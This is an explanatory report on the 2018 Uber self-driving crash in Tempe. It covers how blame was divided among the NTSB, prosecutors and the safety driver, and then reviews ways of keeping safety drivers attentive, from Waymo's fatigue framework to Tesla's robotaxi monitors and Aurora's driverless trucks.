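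Safe Autonomy (2018), a blog on self-driving car safety, reviewed the safety report that Uber published in November 2018 and found its section on system safety "for the most part aspirational". It noted that Uber still relied on its mission specialists to keep the tests safe. Some employees told Business Insider that the new rules had not fixed the internal problems behind the old practices, although a leaked staff survey showed that workers felt good about the cars' safety.

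In an August 2020 update to its self-driving safety report, Uber promised to publish more safety information about the cars. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, described the update as Uber's first major attempt to answer critics since the NTSB's findings. Less than four months later, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, for a stake in the company. The sale came about three years before ATG had expected to finish its safety management system.

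## Who was held responsible, and was the division fair?

Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged over Herzberg's death. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and drew severe criticism from the NTSB, but was never criminally charged. The evidence gives fairly good grounds for holding Vasquez responsible, though the case for blaming her alone is much weaker.

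### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB's three board members settled the probable cause at a public meeting on 19 November 2019. They voted 3–0, according to SiliconANGLE's *NTSB report into fatal Uber crash lays blame with safety driver* (2019). The NTSB statement has three tiers:

| Tier | What the NTSB named |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip |
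| Contributing factors | Uber ATG's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all resulting from its inadequate safety culture |
| Further contributing factors | Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired; the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing |

Part of the main cause given in the statement is disputed. Vasquez's lawyers say she was looking at her work phone, and if they are right, Uber played a larger part in her distraction than the statement suggests.

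Reporters read the NTSB's ranking in opposite ways. SiliconANGLE said the safety driver was "primarily at fault", while ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, called Uber's safety culture "the major culprit". Neither reading is quite right, because the NTSB does not assign fault.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company than the board's ranking of causes did. He opened the meeting by calling the inappropriate actions of the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely Uber's ineffective safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). It seems odd that the board made a symptom the probable cause and the deeper problem only a contributing factor.

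The ranking makes more sense if "probable cause" means the last failure before the crash. The NTSB's report does not define the term. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green suggests that the usage follows an old convention in transport safety of calling the immediate event the probable cause and earlier, more remote ones contributing factors. He objects that the label still implies blame, whatever the investigators intend.

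Green also points out that the NTSB did not apply this convention consistently. Herzberg's crossing came as late as Vasquez's inattention, and she too could have prevented the crash in the final seconds, yet the NTSB put her in the lowest tier. The probable cause statement does not mention the software's failure to predict her path, perhaps because the NTSB regarded such errors as normal in a system under development.

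An attentive operator, better software, Volvo's emergency braking or a different decision by Herzberg might each have prevented the crash. Ranking one failure first is therefore partly a matter of convention.

The NTSB made six recommendations, all about how organisations plan, run or approve self-driving tests. Two went to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber.

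#### Landsberg's statement

The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the outcome in a written statement. He rejected the word "accident" because the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He sharply criticized Vasquez, noting that she knew the rule against using a phone while the car was moving. He thought 73 successful trips had made her complacent, and that ATG had also become complacent when it decided that testing was going well enough to do without a second person.

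This comparison is useful because people usually attribute complacency to operators. Managers who remove a protection because nothing has gone wrong make a similar mistake, and they have months rather than seconds to reconsider it. Landsberg's account of their reasoning may be too generous, though. He wrote that the car was performing as well as expected or better, but the New York Times had reported that the project was falling short of expectations. If the newspaper was right, ATG had less excuse for relying on a single operator.

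### The settlement and the decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on 28 March 2018, ten days after the crash, on undisclosed terms. Her parents and son had also hired lawyers. A settlement compensates relatives and ends their claims without a court deciding who was at fault.

In their 2021 motion to send the case back to the grand jury, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that Uber had settled quickly to avoid a civil lawsuit, in which the family could have demanded internal documents. That is a plausible motive, but companies also settle to limit bad publicity or because they expect to lose. The lawyers also claimed that the settlement kept proof of Uber's culpability hidden, which goes too far because the NTSB later published a great deal of damaging evidence about the company.

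Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had a conflict of interest because they had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. They passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County for a decision on charges.

On 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons beyond "a very thorough review of all the evidence presented". The law firm Jones Day (2019) also noted that the office did not explain its decision further.

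Polk returned the decision on whether to charge Vasquez to Maricopa County, reasoning that clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. She also recommended more investigation, because her office believed the crash video probably did not show the events accurately. She wanted an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

Returning the case to prosecutors with a past link to Uber made sense only if the company's conduct no longer mattered to the case, but Vasquez's defence largely blamed Uber. The link was minor, and there is no evidence that it influenced the charge. Still, the process would have been easier to defend if an office with no connection to Uber had decided both whether to charge the company and whether to charge Vasquez.

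The decision also came more than eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation. Polk's office may have seen much of the same evidence, but it could not have considered the NTSB's conclusions about Uber's risk assessment and oversight. Prosecutors could in principle have looked at Uber again, since a decision not to charge is not an acquittal.

### Why it is harder to charge a company

Prosecutors could build a case against Vasquez from her behaviour on one evening. A camera had filmed her, and streaming records showed what was playing on her phone. Uber's failings were separate decisions made by different people over many months, and they were dangerous mostly in combination.

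Under Arizona's criminal code, a company generally cannot be convicted just for being badly run. Prosecutors can show that it failed to carry out a specific duty imposed by law, but this would have been difficult in Uber's case because Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan or put a second person in the car. They can also show that directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the criminal conduct, but this requires evidence of what particular people at the top knew and did.

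Prosecutors would also have had to show that Uber's conduct caused the death. A defence lawyer could have argued that Uber gave its operator a simple instruction to watch the road, and that the death was caused by her ignoring it rather than by anything the company did. Prosecutors could have replied that Uber knew some operators used phones at the wheel, and that an employer is responsible for dangers it can foresee. It is hard to say which argument a jury would have accepted.

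Robbie Miller's email warning executives about the testing programme had become public nearly three months before Polk's letter. It might have helped show that executives had tolerated a known risk, though they could have answered that they'd had little time to act on it.

A prosecutor could reasonably have concluded that a conviction was unlikely, but Polk made the stronger claim that there was "no basis" for liability. She gave no reasons, so the claim is impossible to assess. If her office thought the law did not cover what Uber had done, saying so would have shown legislators a gap they could fill. If it thought the evidence was too weak, saying so could have led investigators to look for more.

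### The case against Vasquez

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, almost two and a half years after the crash. A grand jury hears evidence from the prosecution and decides whether there is "probable cause" to believe that someone committed a crime. This is unrelated to the NTSB's use of "probable cause", and Kratter and Morrison rightly warned against treating the two as equivalent.

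To convict her of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that her conduct was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. In their motion, her lawyers said that the prosecution had misled the grand jury in several ways:

- It compared her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of someone supervising an automated one.
- It withheld evidence that she was not watching television.
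- It did not say that an Uber whistleblower had warned a detective not to trust the company to be forthcoming.
- It left out NTSB findings that were inconsistent with the police's conclusions.

Kratter and Morrison added that the grand jurors had asked about many of these matters and the indictment passed only "by the slimmest of margins". This is one side's account, written to persuade a judge. But if it is accurate, the grand jury heard a much simpler story than investigators had found.

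Vasquez's lawyers complained that she should have been compared with a reasonable safety driver. People who supervise automation find it harder to stay attentive than people who are driving, so even a reasonable safety driver would have some lapses. But such a driver would also know that watching the road was her main task and that the car was experimental, which makes starting a television show harder to excuse than it would be for a bored commuter. The comparison would therefore have helped Vasquez if she had been reading work messages, but probably not if she had been watching *The Voice*.

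The motion also misstates the NTSB's findings in places. It claims that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns because it comes ninth and tenth in the list of findings, but the list is not in order of importance. The first finding lists matters the NTSB had ruled out, and the second praises the emergency response. The motion also says that the NTSB blamed any inattention directly on Uber's negligence. The NTSB found only that Uber's safety culture had created conditions that contributed to her distraction, and this was not a legal finding of negligence.

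The lawyers' most serious allegation was that Uber had worked "hand-in-glove" with the police from the first night and steered the investigation towards its employee. Cooperation alone does not prove bias. Police would have needed Uber's help to interpret its recordings, as the NTSB did, and the NTSB severely criticised Uber despite making it a party to the investigation. But the risk of bias is greater when investigators are looking for a person to charge and the company helping them could also be charged.

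The motion opens with an email that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, allegedly sent to senior colleagues the day after the crash: "We can afford to make mistakes. We can't afford to slow down." If genuine, the email is damaging, but its meaning is uncertain without the rest of the text. Uber stopped its road tests the same day.

In a later letter to the county attorney, the lawyers argued that prejudice had magnified the television claim. According to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, they called the claim about "a Trans woman and an alleged felon" salacious enough to set off intense publicity. Prejudice may help explain the public reaction, but it has no bearing on which phone she was looking at.

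#### The guilty plea

The case never reached trial. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The two offences differ in an unexpected way:

| | Negligent homicide (original charge) | Endangerment (conviction) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The defendant caused a death | The defendant put someone at substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not any harm followed |
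| State of mind | Criminal negligence: failing to notice a serious risk, in a gross deviation from reasonable care | Recklessness: knowing about a serious risk and consciously disregarding it |
| Status | Felony | In this case, an "undesignated" felony that could become a misdemeanour |

Endangerment is the lesser offence because it does not hold the defendant responsible for a death, but it requires a more blameworthy state of mind. Vasquez formally admitted that she had knowingly taken a risk, whereas the original charge required only that she had failed to notice one. Her admission is closer to the NTSB's view that she had deliberately distracted herself than to the idea that her attention had simply faded.

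The plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking, though. ABC15 reported that the original charge carried a minimum prison sentence of one year, and a defendant offered probation instead has good reason to accept it even if she disputes much of the prosecution's account. The offence she pleaded guilty to also did not require her to admit that she had been watching television.

At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (Newsday, 2023). Defence lawyer Albert Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was bound to happen eventually. Afterwards, County Attorney Rachel Mitchell called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors, but her statement, as reported, did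 not list them.

Maricopa County Superior Court's amended *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) still described the offence as undesignated that September. Vasquez's three-year probation, counted from the July hearing, would have ended in July 2026. If she completed it, the court could then designate the offence a misdemeanour, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

### Was she a moral crumple zone?

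The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

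The term fits parts of this case very well. Uber chose the software, the braking rules and how often to check the videos. It also decided that the safety driver should work alone, although according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), she liked working that way. Her job was to catch whatever the rest of the system missed. When the system failed, the only criminal charge was against her, an hourly-level employee with no power over any of those decisions.

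The obvious reply is that Vasquez was not an innocent bystander to a failure of technology. This reply rests on four points, which the record supports to different degrees:

| Point in the reply | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| She was trained | Well. She had completed a three-week course, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. |
| Uber paid her to watch | Mostly. She also had to log events and, according to her lawyers, follow work messages. |
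| The phone rule was clear | Well on paper, less well in practice. Uber rarely checked, and half of the 18 operators it caught kept their jobs. |
| She was streaming a show | Well. But the records do not establish that she was watching it, and her lawyers said she was only listening. |

The reply makes a strong case that the safety driver had control. Unlike an operator facing a confusing machine, she only had to watch the road and press the brake to prevent the crash. But she could not control how much depended on her attention.

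Green thinks this reply sets too high a standard for people. He argues that nobody could stay focused on the same monotonous road for 73 laps, so her behaviour was an inevitable result of her circumstances. He is right that nobody could do it perfectly, but safe supervision allowed short glances away, and the research does not show that every operator must look away for as long as she did.

Green also says that the system did not meet a basic requirement of Level 3 automation because it failed to prompt the safety driver to take over in time. But her job was to step in without being prompted, so it is fairer to criticise Uber for designing a job that depended on constant watching.

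The dispute over the two phones matters most in judging whether the division was fair. If Vasquez was watching television, she created much of the danger herself, and "crumple zone" describes her part in the crash poorly. If she was reading messages that Uber required her to follow, the term fits much better, because her employer had given her two jobs she could not safely do together. Even then, a trained operator should have known that looking at a phone for many seconds was dangerous.

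Elish's idea also concerns how much of the blame the person absorbs, and Vasquez did not absorb all of it. The NTSB and much of the press criticised Uber harshly, Arizona stopped its testing, and the company paid Herzberg's family. But those consequences fell on a large company. No executive or manager faced a penalty comparable to Vasquez's, who spent almost three years under a homicide charge and was then convicted.

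Vasquez would have been just as responsible for looking away if Uber had also been charged. The division was unfair mainly because prosecutors did so little to explain why the company bore no criminal responsibility. On this evidence, a modest sentence for Vasquez was defensible, and probation reflected some of the mitigating circumstances, but limiting the criminal case to her conduct was harder to defend.

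### What system-level analyses add

Some safety researchers try to avoid choosing between the operator and the company. In *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Neville Stanton and colleagues compared accident models by applying them to the Tempe crash. System-level models treat an accident as the result of interactions between people, equipment and organisations. They usually include managers and regulators as well as the people at the scene, and trace how decisions at one level create the conditions people face at another.

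The findings about Tempe can be arranged in this way:

| Level | Decision or failing | Effect on the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Arizona did not review test plans | Uber did not have to justify its crew size or its protections to anyone outside the company |
| Company | ATG had no one whose only job was to assess testing risks | Nobody had to examine the combined effect of separate changes |
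| Operations | ATG removed the second operator and rarely checked videos | An operator could look away without anyone noticing |
| Car | The software mispredicted paths, and Volvo's braking was off | Safety depended almost entirely on the operator |
| Operator | Vasquez looked down | Nothing was left to prevent the crash |

The facts in the table can be read as a case against Vasquez, because hers was the last failure, or against Uber and Arizona, because each level left more for the next to catch. Replacing Vasquez alone would have achieved little, since the next operator would have had the same job and the same lack of supervision.

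Carl Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) used the crash to build a general framework that groups the sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Epistemic risks concern what people know and what they fail to find out, and they are the easiest to miss when an inquiry concentrates on the driver. For example, Uber's camera footage went unwatched, so managers did not know whether their main protection was working.

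This approach is better for finding things to fix than for deciding who deserves punishment. Almost any accident has causes at several levels, and an investigator can always add another one further back. If everyone contributed, it can look as though nobody was responsible, and that conclusion would be unfair to Herzberg. Analysts who rely on the NTSB's evidence are also limited by its gaps, including the uncertainty about the phones. Courts still have to ask what a particular person or company knew, could have done and had a duty to do.

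### A Tesla driver and a British law

The Tempe prosecution has a close parallel in California. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Newsday describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using a partially automated driving system. The driver pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and a judge sentenced him to probation in 2023.

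Both cases ended with probation for the person in the driver's seat and no charge against the company, but the two people had different responsibilities. The Tesla driver was using a Level 2 feature in an ordinary car, and the law treated him as the driver throughout. Vasquez was supervising a prototype as an employee. Her duty to watch was arguably stronger because it was her job, but Uber had far more power to supervise her and change her working conditions than Tesla had over its car's driver. If anything, the case for also investigating the company was stronger in Tempe.

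Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts some of this liability from the person in the driver's seat to a company. The Act lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it meets legal safety requirements. While the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for the car's driving and can face fines or lose its authorisation.

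The immunity has limits. A user-in-charge must take over when the system issues a proper request, and is responsible for the driving once the time allowed for the handover has passed. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is badly injured. This addresses one difficulty in prosecuting companies by giving them a specific legal duty that they can breach.

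The Act would not have protected Vasquez, however. It counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and Uber had hired her to do that monitoring. The law therefore protects people whom the system allows to stop watching, but leaves a safety driver responsible while the car still needs monitoring. This division is reasonable if the company testing the car also has enforceable duties to make the safety driver's job one that a person can do.

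## Which measures keep safety drivers attentive, and how are they used today?

A company can make a safety driver's job feasible by adding a second person, pointing a camera at the driver, shortening stints behind the wheel, or giving the driver something useful to do while the car drives. No single measure is enough, because a driver who is dozing, one who has picked up a phone, and one who watches the road but trusts the car to brake each need different help.

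Most of the experiments described earlier tested ordinary drivers, many of them in simulators, but two sources are about safety drivers specifically. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for about an hour each. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, describe how Waymo thinks a developer should manage fatigue among its safety drivers, whom Waymo calls "autonomous specialists".

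What drivers were willing to tell researchers in the interviews may differ from what they did on the road. Favaro and colleagues wrote their paper for Waymo, and much of it recommends what a developer should do, so it is better evidence of what Waymo has learned than of how well its methods work.

### An early trial at Google

In 2012 and 2013, the Google project that became Waymo let employees from outside the project try an early system that drove within a lane on freeways. They had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do, and they knew the project was monitoring them. According to Favaro and colleagues, the video showed some using personal devices extensively and some asleep at the wheel for long periods. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention.

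Long drives went worse than short ones. Incautious behaviour appeared in 66% of sessions over 30 minutes and 11% of sessions under 15 minutes. Some of that gap would arise anyway, because a longer session leaves more time for a lapse. Suppose the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45 (illustrative figures, not Waymo's). If lapses were equally likely in every minute, they would appear in about 41% of the long sessions:

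1 − 0.89^4.5 ≈ 0.41

The actual figure was well above that, so people probably got worse as a drive went on. The long drives may also have differed in other ways, such as coming at the end of a working day.

The participants were office workers with two hours of training, and professionals should do better. But the trial is good evidence that telling people the system is experimental and that somebody is monitoring them is not enough on its own to keep them attentive.

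### A second person in the car

A second person can spot hazards, do the logging, and make it embarrassing to put on a television show. Uber went back to two-person crews after the crash. Waymo is less convinced, at least where tiredness is concerned, and Favaro and colleagues give four reasons:

- The second specialist sits to the side and faces forward, with a poor view of the driver's face, and may be busy with other work.
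- Drivers take pride in not seeming tired, and colleagues who like each other are reluctant to report it. Some timed their extra breaks to suit the other person.
- Drivers watch themselves less carefully because they assume that the other person will speak up.
- The second specialist can lose alertness too, especially if the only task is to watch the first.

These reasons come from early investigations and "listening sessions" with specialists, not from a controlled comparison of one-person and two-person crews. A company also saves money if one person is enough. The reasons apply less well to deliberate misconduct, which a colleague can notice more easily than slow blinking.

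Favaro and colleagues at Waymo recommend that new specialists start with a partner and work alone only after an assessment, and then only with certain software releases.

The value of a second person also depends on that person's job. In the Chinese companies, the second person was usually an engineer. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the engineer, who had too much to do, taught him some code so he could help tune the program. If the driver did this while the car was moving, which is unclear, the engineer was adding to his work instead of helping him stay attentive.

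### Cameras that watch the driver

A driver-monitoring camera tracks the driver's eyelids, eyes and head position. Favaro and colleagues recommend using software that detects drowsiness or distraction and alerts the driver with, for example, a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light. Their system can then send live video to several remote raters, who independently rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale.

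These raters also check on drivers the software has not flagged. They cannot tell which clips the software flagged, so an earlier alarm does not bias them. If they see serious fatigue, a supervisor contacts the driver and may suggest a break or have someone collect the car.

A weakness of this system is that some signs appear late. The scale rates a driver as "very drowsy" after they close their eyes for two seconds or longer, and a car at 45 mph travels 132 feet in two seconds. Raters therefore need to act on earlier signs, such as slower blinks or face-rubbing. People are not very reliable at judging sleepiness in others, which is one reason Waymo wants several raters.

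A camera is better suited to catching a driver who looks at a phone, because the driver's eyes or head usually move. But it cannot tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is ready to act. Some ordinary drivers on Volvo's test track looked at the road but were not ready. Favaro and colleagues accept that professional drivers also have to understand that action is needed, and that gaze alone does not show whether they do.

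#### Recordings and consequences

Reviewing recordings after a shift can discourage drivers from looking away on later shifts, though it cannot stop a lapse as it happens. It works only if drivers believe that someone will watch the recordings and that inattention will have consequences, and Uber's operators had little reason to believe either.

What the company punishes also matters. Eight of the drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed said they would be punished or even dismissed for an accident. Accidents are a poor test of supervision because they are rare and often beyond the driver's control. One driver said that if he takes over just before a crash, the company may hold him responsible for being involved in it, and if he does not, he has failed to do his job. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company's way of assigning responsibility was unfair to them.

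Another driver described a more sensible rule, under which his company might reduce a driver's responsibility for a crash in automated mode unless the driver had been asleep, distracted or on the phone. This ties the penalty to behaviour that a camera can record and a driver can control, and a company can penalise that behaviour without waiting for a crash.

People hide what they expect to be punished for, though, so Waymo does not punish specialists for reporting that they are sleepy. Specialists rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and those who score 6 or more should consider a break. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use the scores to judge performance, because drivers would then claim to be more alert than they were.

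### Shorter stints and breaks

The 26 Chinese safety drivers in Chu and colleagues' study usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. Uber allowed four and a half hours at a stretch before the crash and two hours afterwards. Of the 26 drivers, 24 said they had to pay much more attention when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. Few said their attention declined over a long drive, and some said it improved.

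This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory research. Chu and colleagues suggest that the breaks helped, and that busy city streets and worry about their own safety kept drivers alert. They also acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit to neglecting their duty. That is a serious possibility, because a driver could lose his job for admitting that he daydreams at the wheel. The interviews do show that the work is tiring, and one driver called it "very brain-intensive".

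Simulator research suggests that an hour may still be too long on a dull road. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) describes an afternoon test of 20 volunteers in a Ford simulator, without sleep deprivation. The researchers relied on the monotony of automated driving to tire the volunteers and, based on earlier studies, expected signs of fatigue within 15 minutes. However, the volunteers used a Level 3 system and did not risk losing a job, so the result cannot set a limit for professional drivers.

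A fixed limit may also need to change as the software improves. According to some industry guidance, drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. Favaro and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to fatigue, because drivers have less to do when the system is better. A company might reasonably shorten stints as its cars improve, although it will be tempted to lengthen them.

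Rest breaks do little to stop a driver from deliberately ignoring the road. Favaro and colleagues say their measures mostly address unintentional lapses.

### Practising for failures

In a staged-fault exercise, an instructor makes the car do something wrong on a closed course, such as failing to brake for a dummy, and the trainee has to notice and take over. The exercise is meant to give trainees their first experience of a failure outside traffic.

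The Chinese drivers' accounts partly support this. Their training lasted from a few weeks to a few months and moved from simple test grounds to city streets. One driver said there were three strict exams and about half of his group failed. But many told Chu and colleagues that the theory was difficult to apply in an emergency and that they learned more from things going wrong. One knew from his company that the radar often missed low objects, but he said that being startled by an obstacle made him remember it.

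The experimental evidence is indirect because neither the Munich study nor the Volvo study put professional test drivers through staged faults. Experiencing the car's limits may have helped the Munich drivers, and classroom training did not prevent crashes among Volvo's volunteers.

The exercise has limits even if it works as intended. Trainees on a closed course expect trouble, so the practice probably improves their takeovers more than their willingness to keep watching through uneventful weeks. Uber's course already used motorised dummies. Instructors also cannot stage a fault that nobody has discovered, and what drivers learn can go out of date. According to Chu and colleagues, drivers had to relearn the car's behaviour after each software update, and the engineers often gave them only a rough idea of what had changed. A short session after every major release would therefore make more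 sense than one course at the start.

#### How long to wait

Companies also teach drivers how quickly to take over, and their advice differs. One driver told Chu and colleagues that his company wanted him to be less sensitive, because engineers can't learn how the car would react if the driver steps in at once. Another said his manager told him to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. A third admitted that, out of curiosity, he occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road.

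The first company's policy of waiting serves a purpose, because the company tests cars to find their mistakes. But waiting leaves a driver less time to prevent a crash, and on Mill Avenue even an attentive driver would have had less than three seconds to begin braking.

The drivers said that in an emergency they ignored such instructions. Twenty-one of them preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. Some ordinary drivers on Volvo's track did the opposite and left the car to deal with the obstacle. Professionals who have seen a car make many mistakes may be less likely to assume that it will brake. But these drivers were describing their behavior in interviews, and they may find it harder to take control when they have only two seconds.

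### Giving the driver something to do

Another way to keep drivers attentive is to give them more to do. Waymo's specialists can comment aloud on the driving, label objects or rate the car's behaviour. Favaro and colleagues recommend adding spoken prompts when a specialist has been inactive for a certain time or distance. The car might ask about the driving conditions, and the specialist would answer by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. If the specialist misses the prompt, the car may give another. After a second miss, support staff may call the specialist or start watching live video.

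The prompts stimulate drivers and test whether they are alert. Their timing can vary so that experienced drivers do not learn to predict them, and drivers may ignore any prompt if traffic needs their attention. Research that Favaro and colleagues cite found that such tasks improve alertness and driving performance only briefly, so the car has to repeat the prompts.

Giving drivers an extra task to keep them attentive could distract them from the road. In experiments, complacency appears mainly when people have something else to do, so the task could cause the complacency it is meant to prevent. The effect probably depends heavily on the type of task. A driver has to look outside to say what a cyclist is doing, whereas logging an event on a tablet, as Uber's operators did, takes the driver's eyes off the road.

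Some companies ask drivers for a silent version of spoken commentary. Chu and colleagues report that drivers had to perceive and make decisions in parallel with the car, as if they were driving it themselves. This is good advice, but a supervisor cannot check whether a driver is following it. Spoken commentary leaves a record, and supervisors can easily notice a long silence.

### Alerts from the car

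An alert from the driving system can show the driver when to act, but only if the system detects that it is in difficulty. The Level 3 cars that Chu and colleagues' interviewees supervised handed control to the driver in situations the cars could not handle. The Level 4 cars instead entered a safe state, for example by pulling over, and drivers had to judge for themselves when to step in sooner.

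Alerts are much less help when the software is confidently wrong. A developer could instead have the car alert the driver when the software is uncertain. Uber's software began switching its label for Herzberg between "vehicle" and "other" 3.8 seconds before the impact, and by the earlier estimates an alert then would have left an operator about 2.6 seconds to begin braking. But software under development may change its labels often, mostly for harmless objects, and drivers would soon learn to ignore a sound that accompanied every change. The developer would have to limit the alert to objects near the car's path, and Uber's software did not predict that Herzberg would enter that path.

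Waymo also has an alert for safety drivers who don't realize they have switched the self-driving system off. This can happen by accident, for instance when a driver touches the accelerator as the car hits a pothole. The car signals the change at once, but a tired driver may miss the signal and believe that the car is still driving itself. If the driver does nothing, a second alert follows, and then a message to support staff. Favaro and colleagues note that the second alert might distract a driver who has taken over in an emergency, so the system checks how the driver took control before sounding it.

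### Who rides in the car now

Companies still use safety drivers when developing self-driving cars, even if they also run cars without them. By 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, most with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Waymo made its first public-road trip without a driver in 2015. Favaro and colleagues describe specialists mapping streets, testing new hardware and software, and helping prepare the system for new places and conditions. A company entering a new city can therefore use safety drivers there while its cars elsewhere carry passengers without them.

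#### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla took a different approach when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Its cars carried passengers from the start, with a safety monitor in each car. The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene if the system failed, according to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*.

A safety monitor in the passenger seat cannot reach the brake pedal and can at best lean across to pull at the wheel. They can call for remote help or, if the company provides one, press a stop button. A button that commands full braking could be nearly as quick as a pedal, but it cannot steer round a pedestrian or move the car out of a lorry's way. If it commands only a gentle stop, it will do little in the last two seconds before a collision. A passenger-seat monitor is therefore more useful when the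 car is stuck or has stopped somewhere awkward than when it has failed to detect a pedestrian.

Tesla's monitors sometimes sat behind the wheel. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* summarises reports of two Austin crashes in which a monitor was in that seat while a remote operator drove. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both monitors were within reach of the brake but did not prevent the crash. The accounts do not explain why, but when two people can drive, each may expect the other to act.

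Tesla reported nine crashes from July to November 2025. Jacobs divides roughly 500,000 miles by those nine crashes to get one crash every 55,000 miles, and compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because Tesla's count includes minor bumps that a human driver might never report. Jacobs's adjusted human figure of one crash every 200,000 miles narrows the gap, but it is only an estimate.

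By February 2026, the total had reached 14, with minor injuries in two, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. These totals are weak evidence of how useful the monitors were, because they leave out the crashes they prevented. A regulator would need to know how often monitors stepped in and what would have happened if they had not.

Tesla then began removing the monitors. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had announced the removal of the monitors there seven months earlier, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

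Accounts from September disagree about how often Tesla's robotaxis still carried a safety monitor. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* said Tesla had removed monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules kept a person in the car. But TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* said Tesla's standard robotaxis often still had monitors behind the wheel. Tesla has not broken down its unsupervised miles by city, so it is unclear how many cars still had one.

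The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so there is no safety driver to keep attentive. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that public rides began in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November. On the same day, Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026) reported eight crashes in about two months. Without the miles driven or the severity of the crashes, that number cannot show whether removing the safety driver made the service more dangerous.

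#### Observers in driverless trucks

Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division, began running driverless freight trucks on public roads in 2025. At first, an observer sat in the back. Weeks later, the truck maker PACCAR pushed for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the truck still had prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*.

This observer looked like a safety driver but did a different job. Aurora told Lockridge (2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*) that the observer monitored the trip and could help if the truck broke down. A spokesperson said observers "could be in any seat" because they did not interact with the truck in driverless mode.

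If so, moving the observer to the driver's seat added little protection, though other drivers who saw someone there might well have thought otherwise. The move also put the observer at risk of being blamed after a crash for not braking, even though Aurora had not given them that job.

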